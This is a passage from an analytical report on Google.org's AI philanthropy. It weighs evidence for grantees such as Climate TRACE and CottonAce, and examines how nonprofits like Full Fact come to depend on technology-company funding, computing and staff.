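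Lin and colleagues studied only what funders wrote in English, and they say their sample is not statistically representative. They also began from the view that such partnerships involve imbalances of power, which may have influenced how they read ambiguous passages. Most importantly, a call for proposals does not determine what a grantee does. A charity with twenty years' experience of its community can still use that experience when the application form asks about datasets. Finding out whether techno-centric calls produce worse projects would require comparing the results of projects funded under different kinds of call, which the study leaves to future research.

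### WattTime and the world's power plants

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of all 20 Challenge grantees. For WattTime, however, outsiders have tested the product itself.

WattTime's plan to monitor power plants by satellite has grown into a much larger project. According to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*, the Google.org grant led other organisations to ask whether the method would work for other sources of emissions. In 2020 they formed a coalition called Climate TRACE with the former American vice president Al Gore. It now has more than 100 collaborators and publishes free estimates for over 744 million sources of greenhouse gases, from steel mills to ships. Single grants rarely lead to anything on this scale, but Google.org deserves only part of the credit because many others have contributed since.

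Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, checked the estimates for 1,791 American power plants. They compared them with Vulcan-power, their own database, which draws on official monitoring and fuel records. For most plants, it turned out, Climate TRACE had not used AI at all. Its AI method looks at the plumes of water vapour in satellite images to work out how hard a plant is running. Where it lacked such an estimate, Climate TRACE assumed that the plant ran at the national average for its type of fuel. The results for 2019 were very different:

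| | Plants estimated with AI | Plants estimated without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 65 | 1,726 |
| Average difference from Vulcan-power | −1.1% | −50.0% |
| Share within 20% of Vulcan-power | 43% | 9% |
| Difference in total emissions | −5.8% | −14.0% |

The average differences are percentages of the midpoint between the two databases' figures for each plant. The AI method that Google.org paid for was far better than the simple assumption, and its 65 plants were mostly large, responsible for more than a quarter of the emissions in the comparison. But its average error was tiny because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. More than half of the AI estimates were off by over 20%, which matters if a regulator or campaigner wants to single out a particular plant.

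The comparison also has limits that favour neither side. Gurney and colleagues judged a rival database against their own. They looked only at the United States, where good records already exist, whereas the original grant was supposed to help most in countries that publish nothing. Climate TRACE has also kept revising its methods, so its newer figures may be better.

The coalition has since expanded into areas where its estimates seem less accurate. In 2026 Gurney's team examined its estimates for cars and trucks in 260 American cities. They were 70% lower on average than the team's own figures, which have an uncertainty of about 14%, according to Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*. In Indianapolis and Nashville the gap was more than 90%. Vehicles were not part of the 2019 grant, so these results don't assess the original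 project. But they do suggest that rapid growth, which Google's criteria rewarded as scalability, can take a project into areas it can't yet measure accurately.

Checking emissions data is difficult for everyone. In *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 global datasets and found that 15 had been checked for accuracy mainly against other datasets, which may share the same mistakes. The researchers, several of whom work for WattTime, argue that frequent, detailed data will help governments and companies plan emissions cuts.

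That argument is plausible, but it is about a possible effect. Gurney and colleagues mention reports that companies including Boeing and General Motors were signing up to use the data. Crediting WattTime with an effect on the climate would require further evidence, such as a company that changed supplier because of Climate TRACE and emitted less as a result. A controlled trial is hardly possible because the data are free to everyone, but researchers could trace particular decisions and ask whether they would have been different without the data.

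### Wadhwani AI and the cotton farmers

Wadhwani AI, where Moore worked when he wrote his criticism of the field, can claim more directly to have helped people. Its app, CottonAce, lets Indian farmers photograph the pests they have caught. The app counts the insects, estimates how bad the infestation is and advises whether to spray. Google.org gave Wadhwani AI $2 million and lent it nine employees full time for six months.

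Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* credits the app with raising farmers' profits by 20% and cutting pesticide use by 25%. Those would be remarkable gains in India, where cotton supports more than six million rural households. But Google.org doesn't say who measured them, how many farmers were included or whether there was a comparison group. It says only that profits have risen since the app's release. Profits also depend on rainfall, cotton prices and the number of pests that year. Google.org itself says avoidable pest damage can destroy up to half of a year's crop, so a mild season after a bad one could easily raise profits by 20%.

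Google.org presents the example of Jairam, a cotton farmer in Rajasthan whose production rose by more than 40% after he received the app and pheromone traps, which lure insects with a scent. The traps let a farmer see how many pests are about even without the app, so it is unclear how much the app contributed. A fair test would give traps to every farmer and the app to a random half of them, then compare the two groups' profits at the end of the season.

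The evidence of deployment is better. The Indian government has built CottonAce's models into its National Pest Surveillance System, which tracks pests across 50 crops, and the technology is being extended to ten more staples, including rice and wheat. Most of the projects in *Come to us first* never came close to this stage. A government can adopt a tool for bad reasons, as Salta's did, but Indian officials could at least judge CottonAce on several years of use.

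WattTime and Wadhwani AI are probably not typical of the 20 grantees. Donors and journalists like to write about projects that grew, and a grantee whose model was never used outside the laboratory has little reason to publicise that. These two cases show what a Challenge grant could lead to, but not how often grants had such results.

### Flood payments and the evaluations to come

Some of Google.org's more promising work lies outside the Challenge. It has funded GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, to use Google's flood forecasts to help households in Kogi State, Nigeria. GiveDirectly enrolled 30,000 people and made its first payments to those most at risk before the flooding peaked. Google.org reports that families used the money to store food and medicine, bring in crops and protect their belongings.

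The benefits of the forecast should be assessed separately from the benefits of the cash. One recipient, Adi Musa, bought rice seed for the next planting season, which would also have been possible if the money had arrived after the flood. Felix Akor moved his family to higher ground, for which the timing was crucial. An evaluator could isolate the AI's contribution by comparing households paid before a flood with similar households that received the same sum afterwards. Google.org describes the Nigerian results as early successes from a pilot, which is a fair description given that they are accounts from individual recipients.

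Google.org has begun to pay for more serious measurement. It hired IDinsight, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, to study its AI Collaboratives, newer groups of grantees working on wildfires and food security. In the first phase, which ended in March 2025, IDinsight worked out with Google.org and the grantees how each group was supposed to improve lives. The second phase, which sets up monitoring, is scheduled to run until October 2026. IDinsight plans to evaluate impact only after that, and only for selected projects. Because Google.org is paying the evaluator, it will matter whether disappointing results are published along with the good ones.

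Planning the measurement early is sensible, because an evaluator needs to know how people were doing before a project began. It may be too late for the Challenge, whose longest grants should have ended around 2022. An evaluator in Rajasthan now would struggle to find out what cotton farmers earned before they had the app, or to identify comparable farmers whom the national system had not yet reached.

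## Whether company support makes nonprofits dependent

A tool that helps people is still at risk if only one company's support keeps it running. A nonprofit depends on a company if it could not continue its work after the company withdrew its money, staff or technology. Few organisations would stop altogether, so the practical question is what they would have to replace and how much that would cost.

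### What leaving would cost

Nonprofits come to depend on money gradually. A grant pays for new staff, who take on work that other people come to rely on. When the grant ends, the nonprofit has to find another donor, cut something else or dismiss the staff. *The philanthrocapitalism of Google News Initiative* examined newsrooms in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East that had joined Google's support programme for journalism. The newsrooms thought they needed the programme to survive, but then struggled to sustain the projects it had started. Nieman Lab's *Big tech is painting itself as journalism’s savior. We should tread carefully* (2024) quotes the researchers on an emerging "web of dependency". The newsrooms were short of money before they joined, so Google did not create this weakness, but a project they can't afford to continue may make it worse.

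Engineers lent by a company leave on a fixed date and take their knowledge of the software with them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that won a Challenge grant, had seven Google developers for six months, or three and a half years of work. That work would cost about $300,000 at the $85,000 salary of a Claude Corps fellow. Full Fact did not have to pay for all of it again when the developers left, because the software already existed. But as long as anyone uses the software, a nonprofit in that position needs at least one person who understands the code well enough to repair it.

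Technology ties a nonprofit to a company in a less visible way. An organisation with free computing credits writes its software around one supplier's services, stores its data there and trains its staff to use them. To leave, it must move the data, rewrite and test parts of the software, and start paying for computing. Keosha Varela, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compared this to the donor databases that many nonprofits dislike but keep because replacing them costs too much.

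In 2024 Microsoft closed one service of this kind, the Planetary Computer Hub, which had given environmental researchers free computing power since April 2021, alongside a huge library of open data. According to the University of Twente, Microsoft attributed the closure to tighter security requirements. Microsoft kept the data available, but anyone with an active project had to find somewhere else to analyse it, as Wynn and Dockstader explained in *Looking for an Alternative to the Microsoft Planetary Computer Hub?* Their employer, the mapping company Esri, was promoting its own replacement. This required an Esri licence and an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, so researchers who chose it would have become paying Microsoft customers.

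A company's choice of which problems to support can also change a nonprofit's work, and this kind of dependence is the hardest to measure in money. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which funding drew organisations towards data-driven work at the expense of their original missions. Suppose a housing charity spends three years on a grant to predict evictions. By the end it employs data scientists instead of advisers, and other donors know it for its software. To return to its old work, it would have to hire different people and persuade donors to fund something less fashionable.

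### Philanthropy as market research

Some critics think nonprofits' dependence is one of the benefits companies get from giving. For *Big Tech to the Rescue?* (2024), Henriksen attended a Google summit for the Challenge's grantees in February 2020 and interviewed a Google.org employee. The employee described looking for areas where Google's products were already useful and asking how nonprofits could use them. He said the most important factor in measuring impact was whether Google could connect it directly to its products.

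In a chapter written with Lisa Ann Richey, Henriksen argued that Google had learned of a large market of "unmet need" from the applications. Applicants, about half of whom reported no experience with AI, told Google what they wanted to build, what data they had and where they needed help, which would be useful to a company hoping to sell AI to schools and hospitals. Henriksen and Richey also noted that an appendix to Google's report on the applications recommended subsidies for AI infrastructure, discounts on electricity and looser rules on where organisations must store data. Google would benefit from all of these whether or not it made more grants.

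The critics' evidence shows that Google had a commercial interest, but not how much business the Challenge brought in. They also treat applicants' reliance on existing AI frameworks, the free software that programmers use to build models, as a sign that Google was marketing existing technology. This is doubtful because only one of the four frameworks Google listed as examples, TensorFlow, was its own. Facebook, Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley had developed the others. Defenders can use the same finding to argue that applicants were not tied to Google, which did not require them to use its tools. For a similar programme in 2022, Google's *Application details* barred nonprofits from spending grant money on Google products, although Google might still offer them free credits. A better test of market building would compare what grantees spent on Google Cloud after their credits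 ran out with what similar applicants who had won nothing spent.

Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, which supported environmental projects, fits the critics' account better. Microsoft gave its first 20 grantees $235,000 in Azure computing, so they had to use Azure to benefit. Later in 2017 the company raised the programme's budget from $2 million to $50 million. Asked why, Lucas Joppa of Microsoft said the original sum could not satisfy "the overall market demand". That wording could just be an executive's habit, and the fact that the grants came as Azure computing is stronger evidence.

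Nost and Colven (2022), in *Earth for AI*, argued more broadly that many organisations applying AI to climate change want it for surveillance, for greenwashing (making themselves look greener than they are) or for turning algorithms into products. Safir and Sharma (2025), in *Networks, narratives and neocoloniality of AI for Climate Action*, held some nonprofits partly responsible because they help technology companies pursue profit. But a commercial motive does not by itself make a nonprofit dependent. For example, a researcher who uses free Azure credits for one study and then switches to another provider loses very little.

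Companies can also gain data. Applicants to Google.org's accelerator for generative AI had to waive any claim that their proposals were confidential, and Google warned them that it might be working on similar ideas. Even rejected applicants therefore shared their ideas without confidentiality. The records nonprofits hold about people are much more sensitive, and may cover rape, disability or homelessness. Varela asked who decides how AI companies store such records and whether they may train models on them. She named no company that had misused them, but a nonprofit cannot easily withdraw its records once a company has trained a model on them.

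Some sharing may be worthwhile. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* is by a former head of humanitarian response at GiveDirectly, who credits Google.org's tools with getting aid to people faster after disasters. It proposes that nonprofits and governments share more of their knowledge with technology companies, because improving a product that billions of people already use could help more people than a separate charity app. For example, the organisation Karya builds datasets of Indian dialects that Google and Microsoft use. This is a good argument for sharing teaching methods, or language recordings if the speakers consent, but a poor one for sharing the files of a women's refuge.

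### Full Fact loses its Google money

Full Fact is an example of a nonprofit whose corporate backer withdrew. It shared its original Challenge grant of $2 million over three years with Africa Check, Chequeado and the Open Data Institute, according to Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant*. Google developers helped build software that finds claims by politicians, groups them by topic and matches them with similar claims in the media and parliamentary records.

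Google's support grew after the Challenge grant ended. Full Fact's *Funding* lists £522,632 from Google.org for AI work in 2023, more than twice any single year's payment from the Challenge. In 2024, more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income came from Google or funds it supports. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) itemises most of that money, including £443,482 for the AI tools, which was the largest part, £154,070 for research on technology and fact checking, and £46,752 for work on election misinformation.

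On 16 October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or declined to renew all of this funding. It believed that Google and other American technology companies felt they had to please the US administration, which was hostile to fact checking. Neither Full Fact's announcement nor Tobitt's article gives a reason from Google. Google said that a separate decision that year, to stop highlighting fact checks in its search results, was meant to simplify the results, but that doesn't explain why it stopped the grants. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia. This makes it less likely that Full Fact lost its funding because of its performance, though it doesn't establish Google's motive.

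Full Fact's accounts show where some replacement money came from:

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, directly or through the Tides foundation | £848,507 | £360,109 |
| Meta, which owns Facebook | £353,475 | £406,879 |
| Individual donors, including tax relief | £403,139 | £426,692 |
| Peter Samuel Charitable Trust | £25,000 | £210,000 |
| Pears Foundation | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Esmée Fairbairn Foundation | Not listed | £95,000 |

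The Google figures cover only payments that Full Fact lists under Google's name, so they leave out some money from funds that Google supports. Full Fact's total income rose slightly in 2025, to £3.05 million, but it still included some Google money, and managers had to plan for a year without it. At the end of 2025 they cut 11 posts, about a quarter of the workforce. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, told Tobitt that the charity had kept all its main activities but was probably producing fewer fact checks. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation then gave it £400,000, but for a new project to test how reliable AI models are. The charity still reported "significant income gaps" in its Christmas 2026 appeal, on Big Give's *Fighting misinformation*.

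The AI tools survived, and Full Fact, which owns the rights to them, has continued to develop them. The International Fact-Checking Network reported that American newsrooms were being offered subsidised licences. Licence sales are unlikely to replace Google's funding soon. The only AI sale listed for 2024 brought in £93,474, about a fifth of what Google.org gave for the tools that year. Full Fact therefore depended on Google for the scale of its work, but not for its existence or its software.

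Defenders can fairly reply that any large donor creates this risk. Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, gave Full Fact £161,734 in 2023 and does not appear among its larger donors for 2024. But taking money from several technology companies may protect a charity less than it seems to, because the same political pressure can affect them all. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the same year Google withdrew. Full Fact was fortunate that Meta kept paying for fact checks in Britain.

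### Open source and open-weight models

Google.org usually responds to concerns about dependence on technology by asking grantees to release their work as open source. The company then cannot take the software away, and another organisation can continue the project if the grantee fails. But releasing the code doesn't fund its maintenance, and it makes it harder to raise money by selling licences, as Full Fact does. Google, like everyone else, can also use the published code for free.

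Open-weight models can similarly reduce dependence for projects that rely on generative AI. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A nonprofit can move such a model from one computing supplier to another, and the developer can't switch off the nonprofit's copy. With a closed model, which is available only on its maker's terms, the nonprofit may have to accept a higher price or rebuild its service around another model.

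Running an open-weight model still costs money. Weights often take up two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion of them needs about 140 gigabytes of memory just to hold them, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. If a suitable machine costs $3 an hour to rent, keeping it on all year costs about $26,000. A small charity would probably do better to pay a hosting company per request or use a much smaller model that runs on a laptop.

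Staff time may cost more than the machine. Someone has to protect users' data, install updates and check that a replacement model gives safe answers, which is a serious job at a suicide helpline. Free computing can also be withdrawn, as it was from users of the Planetary Computer Hub, who kept only the open data and open-source software. Open-weight models make it easier to leave a supplier, but mainly for organisations that already have a competent engineer and a computing budget.

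### Which safeguards have been tried

The cheapest safeguard is an exit plan agreed before the gift begins. Varela advised nonprofits to decide in advance how they could switch suppliers and what they would do when the free tools and staff were gone. A useful plan would estimate the software's running costs at full price, name someone to maintain it, and require the company to return data in a form other systems can read. NTEN, a nonprofit technology network, offers sample policies on AI, and Independent Sector, an American association of nonprofits, has convened experts to write an ethical framework. But Varela found little comprehensive guidance on whether to accept such gifts or how to avoid lock-in.

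Data terms should be just as easy to write, but a small charity has little power to insist on them. Even the University of California became ineligible for the grants after it refused Google.org's terms for 2026. According to Warner, the university was working with other American universities to explain to Google why they objected. Negotiating together seems the right approach, and small charities need it more than universities do.

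Longer funding has been tried at least once. Google.org supported Full Fact's tools from 2019 to 2025, twice as long as the original grant, and Full Fact still described the end as abrupt. The extra years gave the charity time to build tools worth keeping, but also let it expand in ways that relied on the money. If Google.org had promised to reduce payments over two years, Full Fact would have had time to find other donors before it had to cut jobs.

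Lin and colleagues recommend that funders pay for maintenance after a tool is in use. Google.org's later grants to Full Fact did roughly this, and the OpenAI Foundation's unrestricted grants can be spent this way. Varela suggests that AI companies subsidise the salaries of fellows whom nonprofits hire permanently. This would keep the fellows' knowledge in the nonprofit, but it would eventually have to pay their whole salaries. She also proposes that companies give nonprofits shares, which could provide money for longer than a grant. Owning shares would also give a charity a financial reason to want the company to prosper, which is awkward if the charity may need to criticise the company.

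Pooled funds already exist. The Cooperative AI Foundation runs a call for research proposals with money from Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. Its *Google Funding Conditions* require anyone who takes Google.org's money to release code under an open licence within three months. Applicants who refuse can still receive money from the other funders, a choice the University of California did not have.

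Paying through an intermediary does not by itself protect grantees. Much of Full Fact's Google money came through a Google.org fund at the Tides foundation, and it stopped along with the rest. A fund would protect grantees only if the company paid in several years' money in advance and let other people decide who receives it. *The Perils of 'Tech for Good' Lie in its Politics of Helping* rejects this approach and argues that technology companies should reform their core business instead of trying to help. Companies could do both, and a charity that has just lost a third of its income would probably want funding before the reform happens.
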